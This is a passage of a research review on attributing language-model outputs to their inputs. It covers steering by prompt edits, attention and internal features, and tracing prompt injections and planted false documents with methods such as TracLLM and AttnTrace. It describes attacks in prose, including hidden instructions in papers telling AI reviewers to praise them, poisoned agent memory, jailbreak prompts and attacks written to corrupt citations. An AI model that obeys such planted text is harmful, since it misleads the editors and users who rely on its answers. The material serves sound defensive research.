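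Some of this improvement may come from how the benchmark was made. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one system, a text-game agent, inserting the error also removed all reasoning after it. Choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A judge could therefore score highly on such runs by using this clue instead of checking the steps. *CatchBench* (2026) also notes that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed, whereas a user may not know that anything is wrong.

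Correctly identifying the step where a run went wrong may not be enough to prevent the next failure. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads an outdated instruction file that allows invoices under $50,000 to follow the standard payment process, although the current limit is $25,000. The agent sends a $45,000 invoice through the standard process, and later steps go ahead without the review it needs. The run goes wrong at the decision about the invoice, but the developer has to correct the file. Finding the cause here means identifying an input, which is the purpose of attribution scores.

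The best evidence that diagnoses of agent failures lead to repairs comes from an automated test. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from earlier runs into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. No developer read the diagnoses, so it remains unknown whether they would help a person repair an agent.

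## Can the output be steered by acting on the inputs that drive it?

Suppose a shop owner asks a language model to write to a customer about an unpaid invoice, and the letter is too harsh. An attribution method would probably give "unpaid invoice" a high score, because the model would write a very different letter without those words. But deleting them would remove the letter's purpose without making it gentler. Adding "keep the tone friendly" would probably work, but no attribution method can score words that aren't in the prompt yet.

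Steering means deliberately changing a model's output. A person or program can do this by editing the prompt, changing how much weight the model gives to parts of it, or altering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Attribution scores could show where to act, but finding an influential input is not enough to control the output.

### Why a high score is not enough

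Most scores measure how much less likely the original text becomes when part of the prompt disappears, not what the model will write instead. In an invented example, the prompt mentions that the customer ignored two reminders, and the owner considers changing that sentence:

| Kind of letter | Original prompt | Sentence deleted | Replaced with "She has been a customer for ten years" |
|---|---|---|---|
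| Harsh | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The sentence gets a high score for harshness, log(0.60/0.20) or 1.10, but deleting it mostly produces neutral letters, and a friendly one remains unlikely. Replacing the sentence works much better, but one could not have predicted this from the score, which contains no information about the new sentence. A contrastive score for harsh over friendly would be 1.50, which would correctly show that the sentence favors harshness, but not that deleting it usually leads to a neutral letter.

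An edit can also have side effects. If the sentence about the reminders is also why the letter mentions an earlier deadline, editing it to soften the tone could remove the deadline too. The input that needs work may also have a low score. If the prompt already asked for a friendly tone but the request had little effect, the owner needs to strengthen that instruction.

### Editing the words with the highest scores

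Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, propose ConceptX, a method that finds influential words which software can then edit. It works as follows:

1. Pick out the content words in the prompt, such as nouns and verbs, and ignore words like "the" and "of".
2. Form random combinations of the content words. In each one, delete the words that are left out, or replace them with neutral alternatives or antonyms.
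3. Have the model answer each altered prompt, and measure how similar the answer is to a target. The target can be the original answer or an aspect such as "harmful".
4. Score each word by the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.

The first steering test used film reviews. Each method identified the word that most affected a model's judgment of a review's sentiment, positive or negative, and software replaced that word with its antonym. A separate classifier then measured how much the probability of the original sentiment changed. One of the competing methods was TokenSHAP, which computes Shapley values for single tokens and is different from TokenShapley.

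| How the word was chosen | Shift for Gemma-3-4B | Shift for Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| ConceptX with neutral replacements | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini names the word | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Amara and colleagues think TokenSHAP did better on Gemma because that model relies on words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX ignores. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the most important word worked best for both models. The classifier rated the edited review rather than anything the model wrote afterward, so the test shows that these methods can find emotionally important words but is weak evidence that they can steer generated text.

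The second test is closer to steering, because an automatic judge rated the model's answers. Amara and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 1,113 prompts designed to get harmful answers past its safety training, and compared several defenses:

| Defense | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Delete a random word | 38.3% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 32.8% |
| Delete the top word from TokenSHAP | 31.2% |
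| Delete the top word from ConceptX | 24.2% |
| Delete the word that GPT-4o mini names | 23.3% |
| Add a reminder to behave responsibly | 22.3% |

ConceptX nearly halved the success rate. But deleting a random word achieved over a third of that reduction, and a reminder in the prompt did slightly better without any attribution. Amara and colleagues argue that ConceptX is still valuable because, unlike a reminder, it shows which word was responsible.

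The type of edit also mattered. Replacing a word in a film review with its antonym shifted the sentiment more than deleting it. But deleting the top ConceptX word worked better on harmful prompts, where 24.2% of attacks succeeded after deletion, compared with 30.8% after replacement. Many of the harmful words were nouns such as "drug", which have no obvious antonym, so the software often inserted a random word and left the harmful intent in place.

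Scoring input words by their effect on a specific property of the output helped to find what drove that property in one task but did not help to control the output in another. In a test of gender bias, Amara and colleagues added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to neutral instructions. Scoring words by their effect on gender bias ranked the gender word first almost twice as often as scoring them by their effect on the original answer. In a separate test, the researchers tried to block attacks by deleting the top-scoring word. When they scored words by their effect on harmfulness, 31.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 28.1% when they used the same method but scored words by their effect on the original answer.

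In all these tests, software chose which word to change and how to change it. The reported results for harmful prompts also measure only safety. If deleting a word turned a request into nonsense and the model gave a harmless but useless reply, the defense would count as a success, even though a user with a legitimate request would not get a useful answer.

An earlier method, Token Distribution Dynamics, used similar edits on older models. It relies on the fact that a language model can predict the next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a target token *t* with that of an alternative *a* at each position *i*, and score a token by how much it changes the difference:

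$$r_i = p_i(t) - p_i(a), \qquad c_i = r_i - r_{i-1}$$

For the prompt "Joel complains about those", the target could be "drivers" and the alternative "driver". If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01 after "about", and 0.20 and 0.01 after "those", the difference rises from 0.01 to 0.19, so "those" gets a score of 0.18. A single forward pass gives the scores for the whole prompt. A second version starts from the last token and adds the earlier ones step by step. The steering tests used the sum of the two versions' scores.

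To reduce toxic language, Feng and colleagues used a list of toxic words as the targets and all other words as the alternatives, then replaced the top 15% of tokens in each prompt with a space token. On 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text, this lowered the average toxicity of continuations by GPT-2, an early language model, from 0.49 to 0.20, as scored by an automatic rater. Choosing the tokens by contrastive gradient norm lowered it to 0.24, and a word filter lowered it to 0.36. The continuations stayed about as fluent as before.

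For sentiment, the software replaced the highest-scoring token in a neutral prompt with "positive" or "negative". Inserting "positive" raised the share of positive continuations from 52% to 78%, and inserting "negative" raised the share of negative ones from 48% to 87%. Two gradient methods reached 84% and 85% for negative text with the same kind of replacement, so much of the effect probably came from the word "negative" itself. The fluency and variety measures don't show whether the continuations stayed on the original subject after the prompt lost one of its few words.

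Prompting GPT-2 for a different style lowered toxicity only slightly, to 0.47. Unlike GPT-2, the newer Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions, and a reminder worked better on it than any word deletion. As models get better at following instructions, users who want a different output have less need to find and remove the word that caused the old one.

### Raising the model's attention to chosen words

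When a model ignores an instruction, a user can leave the words as they are and increase their weight. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, proposed an early method for this, called PASTA. The user marks part of the prompt, and in selected attention heads PASTA shrinks the attention that every other token receives:

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

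Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention that token *i* gives to token *j*, and *C*ᵢ rescales the results to add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01. If the marked words had 20% of a head's attention, they now have 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or about 96%.

Steering every attention head worked worse than steering a few dozen well-chosen ones. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues tried each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked highly on all of them. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) points out that this search takes more computation than putting emphasis marks around words in the prompt. However, the search happens only once for each model.

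Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on four tasks: answering in JSON (a structured data format), replacing "he" and "she" with "they", identifying a person's occupation from a biography, and using a new fact that contradicts an old one. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Asterisks around the important words | 49.4 | 40.6 |
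| Prompt with three worked examples | 73.5 | 59.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 85.9 | 77.8 |
| PASTA, heads chosen partly on the same task | 95.5 | 85.2 |

PASTA averaged much higher than the prompts, but the version in the last row used 1,000 labeled examples of the task, while the best prompt used three. A developer with that many examples could also fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), and the main comparison did not include fine-tuning. Both models are also old and weren't specifically trained to follow instructions, so a plain prompt would probably do better today.

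The JSON task shows that emphasizing one instruction can make the rest of the answer worse. With a plain prompt, GPT-J produced valid JSON 28.8% of the time and valid JSON with the right occupation 25.1% of the time. When PASTA emphasized the final instruction, using attention heads chosen partly on this task, these figures became 91.5% and 18.6%. The share of valid answers that were also correct fell from about 87% to about 20%. Putting three worked examples in the prompt instead gave 84.2% and 72.7%, which most users would prefer. PASTA improved both figures on LLaMA-7B, with heads chosen in the same way, so the damage is not inevitable.

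These tests used a fixed rule to select the words to emphasize, such as the first sentence of every biography. The rule depended on knowing in advance where the useful information was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users could mark words in a chat interface, but they did not test this. A user who emphasizes a wrong fact could make the model more likely to repeat it.

Later methods make the adjustment less crude. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes SpotLight, which acts on all heads, so there is no need to search for good ones. SpotLight adds a bonus to an instruction's raw attention scores only when the instruction receives less than a target share of a head's attention. For example, raising the share from 10% to 30% takes a bonus of 1.35, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the odds 0.3/0.7 and 0.1/0.9.

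*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) applies the idea to programming. It finds that models pay less attention to the prompt as they write more code, a problem it calls attention dilution. This resembles the earlier finding that later tokens depend more on what the model has already written. The method strengthens the influence of selected prompt tokens without further training, and the paper reports consistently better code generation. Its experiments don't show whether a programmer who chose the tokens would get code closer to what they wanted.

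### Changing features inside the model

Some properties of a text, such as a translator's personal style, are hard to trace to a word in the prompt or to describe in an instruction. Researchers can try to control them through the model's activations, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Most features are zero at any moment. Many respond to a recognizable subject or property, so a researcher can raise or lower one and pass the changed activations back to the model.

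Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a standard procedure for a single feature. If the feature has the value *z* and the researcher sets it to α, the activations *x* become:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

The vector *d* is the feature's direction, which the autoencoder learned in training. Raising a feature from 2 to 10 adds 8*d* to the activations. The rest of the activations stay the same at that point, but the change can affect everything the model computes afterward.

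Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, used features to imitate individual literary translators. They took novels in seven languages, each with two professional translations into English, and tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put 20 passages by the chosen translator into a prompt and record the features. Do the same with passages by the other translator or with the model's own translations.
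2. Select 40 features for each style that best distinguish the two sets of prompts.
3. Compute the average value of each selected feature in its own set.
4. While the model translates a new passage, raise the features of the wanted style and lower the others toward these averages, with an adjustable strength.

Trained classifiers judged the style. They distinguished the two translators and the model with 86% accuracy on average. The table shows the probability they gave to the chosen translator, followed by COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality (higher is better).

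| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 / 0.69 | 0.08 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.70 |
| Prompt describing the style | 0.20 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| Prompt with 20 examples | 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned changes to activations (ReFT) | 0.22 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.38 / 0.70 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.33 / 0.72 |

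Feature steering did about as well as giving the model 20 examples. Sarti emphasizes that it doesn't require processing those examples with every new passage. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation, though, so the method is practical mainly for models that already have one. In fewer than 30% of passages, steering succeeded in turning a machine-like translation into one that the classifier assigned to the chosen translator.

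The steering strength has to stay within limits. On the 2B model, a strength of 5 gave a good balance, but translation quality fell sharply at strengths of about 10 and above. At strengths of up to 150, the classifier rated nearly all translations into English from some languages as human, even though many were nonsense. Choosing the strength from the classifier's results alone would therefore have led to a useless setting.

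An algorithm chose the features, and the examples came from a dataset, not from a translator using the system. It's unclear whether a translator would notice the result. Scalena and colleagues asked two people to identify 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* as human or machine translations, and they were right only about 60% of the time. Telling two human translators apart is probably harder. GPT-4o also wrote a description of the style from 20 examples, to be used as a prompt. This prompt worked less well than feature steering, but a translator could read the description and correct it.

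### Comparing steering with prompts and fine-tuning

In translation, feature steering and a prompt with examples were nearly equal. A broader comparison was less favorable to steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether various methods could make Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts at each of four places inside the models. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

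$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept while ignoring the question. The score reflects some side effects, but it doesn't show whether a fluent answer has become less accurate.

Prompting steered the output best, followed by fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Only one method that changes activations came close to prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues developed it themselves, and it learns a direction from labeled examples. The test material came from concept descriptions and language models. GPT-4o mini wrote the steering prompts, so the result compares automatic methods and doesn't measure how well people write prompts.

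Jørgensen and Hansen replied that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders because it used poor feature labels. They labeled features with the tags that users had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They kept the 50 best matches on each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, feature steering then performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

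Prompting also improved with these simpler labels and remained ahead. Selecting the best matches makes the task easier than it would be with a user, who may ask for a concept that has no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

The results look different when the aim is to prevent harmful answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, compared two safety prompts with steering on three models. They tested a method of their own that selects sparse autoencoder features, and a simpler one that needs no autoencoder. The simpler method subtracts the average activations for unsafe answers from those for safe answers, then adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. These are the results for the instruction-trained version of Gemma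 2 9B:

| Method | Safe responses | Accuracy on math problems |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Better of two safety prompts | 88.6% | 74.8% |
| Difference between average activations | 95.1% | 75.2% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 97.6% | 71.7% |

Both steering methods were clearly safer than the prompts. But steering with features was only 2.4 percentage points safer than the simpler method, and its math accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor based on an average of general performance measures. That average mixes percentages with a fluency score of about 5, which makes the loss in math accuracy look smaller.

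Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can test every possible prompt, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. They also converted the safety prompts into changes to the model's activations, which resisted attacks better than the prompts did. One plausible reason for the difference from AxBench is that an attacker's text can directly counteract a safety prompt, while the attacker can't edit a change inside the model. This advantage matters more to a company defending its system than to someone who wants a friendlier letter.

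*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) connects the two approaches by showing that changing an existing token's activations can sometimes have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a word to the prompt. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2 in the head's weighted average, and an added word would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they would have a combined weight of 4 and an average value of 5, so the head produces the same output if steering gives the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of 5. The proof covers attention at a single layer and holds the other tokens' activations fixed, so it doesn't establish that whole models respond identically.

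Zhu and Zhu steered only for a short span starting at the last prompt token, rather than at every generated token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the intended effect and did less harm to the models' general abilities. The trade-off between the two was competitive with prompting, and better in some settings. Earlier comparisons may have underrated steering because they applied it for too long, but prompting remains a strong alternative.

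Prompting also works with closed models, whose attention and activations users can't change. Orgad and colleagues note that safety concerns about these models often motivate interpretability research. Fine-tuning requires training data and produces a new version of the model, so it is a poor fit for someone correcting a single answer.

### Who chooses the change?

People took part in a few of these studies, mainly as judges. Feng and colleagues had people rate how well different methods controlled the text. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish bachelor's students rated steered answers. The students tended to be more generous than the automatic judge on some scores, but there was no clear evidence that the automatic judge favored a particular method.

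None of the main results involved a person starting with an unsatisfactory output, deciding what to change and using the method to change it. To do this, a user would need to know which word to replace and with what, which passage to emphasize, or which feature corresponds to the change they want. In the experiments, software or a fixed rule made these choices, often using labeled examples that an ordinary user would not have. To show that users gain control, a study would have to let them set their own goals and make these choices themselves. The closest approach is a dashboard that lets users change a chatbot's internal assumptions about them, but not how it weighs the words of the prompt.

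## Does tracing influence protect against bad context?

Google's AI Overviews, which summarizes search results, once suggested adding glue to the sauce when someone asked about cheese not sticking to pizza. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces the advice to a joke in a Reddit comment that had become part of the model's context. Nobody had attacked the system, but an attacker could have planted a similar comment. More often, bad context is just irrelevant and distracts the model from the page that contains the answer.

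Attribution scores can show which passages an answer came from. Whether the user should keep or remove those passages depends on what is wrong with the context.

### Answering again with less context

If irrelevant text distracts a model, removing it should improve the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with a simple procedure:

1. Have the model answer the question with the whole context.
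2. Use ContextCite to score each sentence by its influence on that answer.
3. Keep only the *k* highest-scoring sentences and have the model answer again.

They used Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles, and ran 256 ablations per answer. For HotpotQA, they kept the whole document around each high-scoring sentence so the model had the surrounding information.

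The F1 score measures how well the words of a short answer match those of the correct one. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the correct answer is "Steven Wilson" and the model writes "Steven John Wilson", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.8.

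The average F1 score rose on both datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept the top 2 to 16 sentences for HotpotQA and the top 8 to 128 for Natural Questions. Keeping 128 would leave many articles whole, because the average article in their sample had 103 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues later repeated the test on 4,000 HotpotQA questions with AT2, which estimates influence from attention weights. Each question requires information from two passages, and most of the other passages in its context are distractors. The models did much better when they received only the two correct passages, which shows how much harm the distractors did. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with ContextCite's procedure at 32 ablations. AT2's scores need little computation, but the model still had to write its answer twice. AT2 had learned its coefficients from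 HotpotQA's training questions, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar material.

### When pruning cannot help

Pruning the context to the passages behind a wrong answer can lead a model to a right one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can fail on a long context in two ways. It may find the right passage but misread it because of the surrounding text, in which case pruning removes the distraction. Or it may rely on the wrong passage, in which case pruning keeps that passage and may discard the one with the answer.

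In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It misreads the right passage in 25 cases and relies on the wrong one in 15. If pruning corrects 10 of the 25 misreadings and spoils 3 correct answers, the number of correct answers rises to 67. The 15 answers based on the wrong passage will probably stay wrong. Users may become more confident in them because the model has given the same answer twice, but the second answer is not independent confirmation, since the first determined what the model read the second time.

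A retrieval filter avoids this problem by comparing each passage with the question before the model answers, but it could discard a passage needed for the answer. For example, if the question is where a film's director was born, the director's biography may not mention the film, so the filter could discard it. Attribution might keep the biography because the model used it.

Both experiments show that pruning can be better than leaving everything in the context, but many systems already filter what they retrieve, and neither experiment compared pruning with a good filter. The ContextCite test left out any context that did not fit into Llama-3-8B's window of 8,192 tokens, so it provides little evidence about recent models that accept hundreds of pages. Those models may be harder to distract with a few irrelevant paragraphs, but users also give them far more irrelevant text.

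### Why a successful attack should score high

Pruning makes matters worse if the first answer came from an attacker's text, because it keeps that text and removes genuine passages that might have contradicted it. In this case the user needs to remove the highest-scoring passages and keep the rest.

The attacker's text may be a prompt injection, which gives the model instructions, or knowledge corruption, which puts a false statement in a document that the system is likely to retrieve. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, which found that researchers from 14 universities had put hidden instructions in their papers. The instructions, in white or tiny text, told AI reviewers to write positive reviews.

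A successful attack, by definition, changes the output. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer with a probability of 0.90 when the injected sentence is present and 0.001 when it is absent. The sentence's ablation score is then log(0.90/0.001), or 6.8, probably far higher than any other sentence's score. But if the attacker inserted the sentence in several places, leave-one-out would miss it, just as it misses other duplicated text.

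Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite would rank injected text first, and report that it did so more than 95% of the time. The results varied between three sets of attacks:

| Model and type of attack | Cases | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimized by an algorithm | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimized by an algorithm | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

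Pooling all 133 cases gives about 95%, but more than two-thirds of them come from the set with the best result. The two smaller sets have too few cases for precise estimates.

ContextCite may not rank an injection first when it changes only a small part of the answer. In one case, the user asked what a Japanese pool player was famous for, and the injected text made the model mention the wrong type of pool. The rest of the answer still came from the article, so the injection ranked in the top three for the whole answer but not first. A user who noticed the error could run ContextCite on only the wrong phrase, which would probably move the injection up the ranking. ContextCite also did not rank the injected text first in a case where the attack was supposed to make the model refuse to summarize an article, but the model wrote a computer program to summarize it instead.

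### TracLLM and AttnTrace

TracLLM is meant for long contexts. The user chooses a number *K* of passages to find. In each round, TracLLM keeps the *K* highest-scoring groups of passages and splits them into smaller groups, until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and *K* set to 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and needs about six rounds of at most ten groups each.

Besides removing each group and presenting it alone, TracLLM calculates the group's Shapley value, and it uses the highest of the three scores. For the Shapley value, it averages only the largest 20% of the group's contributions, because an ordinary average would dilute a contribution that is large only when certain other text is present. Wang and colleagues give the example of two facts, that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie,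 so each contributes a lot only when the other is already present.

They also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values will find every responsible passage if *K* is large enough and the model produces the output either only when all the responsible passages are present or whenever any one of them is. Under these assumptions, an attacker can't make a text effective without making it traceable. Real attacks may fall between these two cases.

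The same group later developed AttnTrace, which uses attention weights and is much faster. Simply averaging these weights is unreliable for two reasons. First, attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as periods, so the other tokens mostly add noise. Second, passages that push the model toward the same output share the attention. If an attention head treats *m* tokens identically, each can receive at most 1/*m* of the head's attention.

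AttnTrace therefore averages only the *K* tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, and it repeats the calculation on *B* random subsets of the context. The score of passage *t* is:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,t \in C_b} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top}_K(t)} a_i^{(b)}$$

Here *C*_b is one of the subsets, and *a*ᵢ is the attention from the response to token *i*, averaged over all heads and layers. By default, *K* is 5, *B* is 30 and each subset contains 40% of the passages. If an attacker has planted five similar passages, a subset contains only two of them on average, so each can receive a larger share of the attention.

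Wang and colleagues compared AttnTrace with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words from the MuSiQue dataset, divided into passages of 100 words. In another, they planted five false documents for each HotpotQA question, and the system retrieved 50 texts in total. Every method had to return five passages. The table shows precision (the share of those five that were malicious) and the time per answer in seconds.

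| Method | Injected instructions: precision | Time | False documents: precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected with repeated attacks. ContextCite was slower than it would be in ordinary use because it ran with 500 ablations to roughly match the computation used by TracLLM.

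A much simpler method, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the original answer is, nearly matched TracLLM. On the injected instructions, it had the same precision and took about a hundredth of the time. It was as precise because each copy of the instruction was enough to cause the wrong answer. The method does poorly when an attack needs two passages together. In a test of such attacks on GPT-4o-mini, it found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. In similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B, AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98%, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

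Removing the flagged passages usually stopped the attack. With three injected instructions per MuSiQue document, removing the five passages TracLLM ranked highest cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3%. With three false documents per HotpotQA question, the rate fell from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer without any attack. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks on a healthcare agent's memory, which stores records of earlier tasks. For one attack, AgentPoison, the success rate fell from 93% to zero. These figures measure only how often the attacker's aim succeeds, and a model that stops giving the attacker's answer can still give a different wrong one.

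AttnTrace can also help with closed models. Wang and colleagues took answers from GPT-5 and several other closed models and traced them through Llama-3.1-8B, whose attention weights are available. When instructions were injected into GPT-5's context, AttnTrace flagged 92% of the malicious passages, and removing all the passages it flagged lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Both models probably attend to a blatant instruction, but a subtle misreading by GPT-5 would be harder to trace this way.

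### High influence is not proof of malice

In these comparisons, TracLLM and AttnTrace return a fixed number of passages whether or not anyone has attacked the system, so every passage they flag in a clean document would be a false alarm. When Wang and colleagues inserted only one malicious instruction and TracLLM returned five passages, it found 93% of the malicious passages, but its precision was 0.24, meaning that about three-quarters of the passages it flagged were not malicious.

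An injected instruction and legitimate evidence can have equally high influence scores. When a model correctly answers a question about a contract, the payment clause may raise the probability of that answer from 0.02 to 0.90. An injected instruction could raise the probability of a wrong answer by the same amount. A program that automatically deleted the highest-scoring passage would remove the injected instruction, but it would also remove the payment clause when the model was answering correctly.

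An innocent passage can also cause a bad output. In one of ContextCite's test cases, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the text injected as an attack. This attribution was probably accurate, because the model refused to discuss the sentence even without the attack.

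TracLLM and AttnTrace both start from an output already known to be bad, for example because a user reported it or a fact-checking system flagged it. They then find its cause, so they are more useful for investigating an attack than for detecting one.

A second program can judge the flagged passages. Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace to select the three most influential passages in each MuSiQue document and gave only those to an existing injection detector. They tested two detectors against six kinds of attack. On its own, DataSentinel flagged every clean long document as malicious but missed no attacks. With AttnTrace, it flagged at most 6% of clean documents but missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the kind. The other detector, AttentionTracker, improved on both measures, with false alarms falling from 13% to at most 6% and misses on the basic attack falling from 64% to 21%.

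Even a false-alarm rate of 6% can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 documents and 10 contain an injection. The detector would wrongly flag about 600 clean documents. If it missed a fifth of the attacks, it would find eight. A person would have to read about 76 flagged documents for each real attack found. Starting from outputs that users have reported reduces this work but misses any attack that nobody noticed.

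Attackers who know about a defense can adapt to it. The clearest example in these studies involves a simpler method that asks the model itself to cite the passages behind its answer. On questions from Natural Questions with planted false documents, GPT-4o's precision with this method fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when the false documents were also written to influence the citations. TracLLM and AttnTrace don't rely on the model's own citations. Wang and colleagues, who developed AttnTrace, report that it withstood an attack they designed against it, but others might design a better one. An attacker might also aim for a small change in the answer, which users are less likely to notice and which can lower the injection's rank, as in the pool player case.

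### What a person does after a flag

In a realistic example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an online paper of about 18,000 words that contained hidden instructions, and strongly recommended accepting it. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to score the paper in 100-word segments. The highest-scoring segment contained an instruction to write a positive review and leave out any negatives.

The instruction was invisible on the page, so a journal editor who opened the PDF there might see nothing unusual, but the software that converts the PDF into text for the model still extracts it. A useful warning therefore has to show the extracted text, along with the document's name and the part of the answer it influenced.

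An instruction is fairly easy to judge once a person can read it, since a research paper has little reason to tell a language model what to write. False statements are harder to judge. Most people would recognize the glue recipe as a joke, but a planted document that gives the wrong date for a product launch looks like any other source. The reader has to check the date elsewhere, and the score helps only by showing which claim to check.

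If the passage is malicious or wrong, the user can remove it and have the model answer again. This may take more than one round. Wang and colleagues inserted ten malicious instructions into each document, ran TracLLM, removed the five passages it ranked highest, and repeated this until the output changed. This took 2.11 runs on average and cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. If the flagged passage is sound, the user should leave it in place and look for another cause, such as a misreading.

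The precision and success figures come from automatic tests in which the researchers knew where they had put the malicious text. The tests didn't measure how often an editor or analyst would recognize that text among five flagged passages, or would mistakenly delete a sound one.

If the passage came from a shared collection, whoever maintains the collection also needs to remove or correct the document. Otherwise the system may retrieve it again for the next user who asks a similar question.

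## Do people rely on answers more appropriately when they see where these came from?

Chatbots and AI search engines increasingly attach links to their answers, and readers may accept more answers as a result. That helps only if the extra answers they accept are mostly right. In an invented example, a reader judges 100 answers without links and 100 similar answers with them, and 80 in each set are right.

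| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 18 |
| All answers accepted | 92 | 96 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

When the system gives citations, the reader trusts it more but makes no more correct decisions and catches half as many errors. This could leave the reader worse off. If rejecting a right answer adds five minutes of work and accepting a wrong one adds an hour of repairs, the total extra work rises from 980 minutes to 1,090.

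Better citations might lower acceptance. If the reader accepted 78 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, acceptance would fall to 86 and correct decisions would rise to 90. This can happen only if the citations look different to the reader when the answer is wrong.

### Can attribution separate right answers from wrong ones?

A statement is probably less reliable if the sentences that drove it don't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea with Llama-3-8B and the two question-answering datasets from their pruning test:

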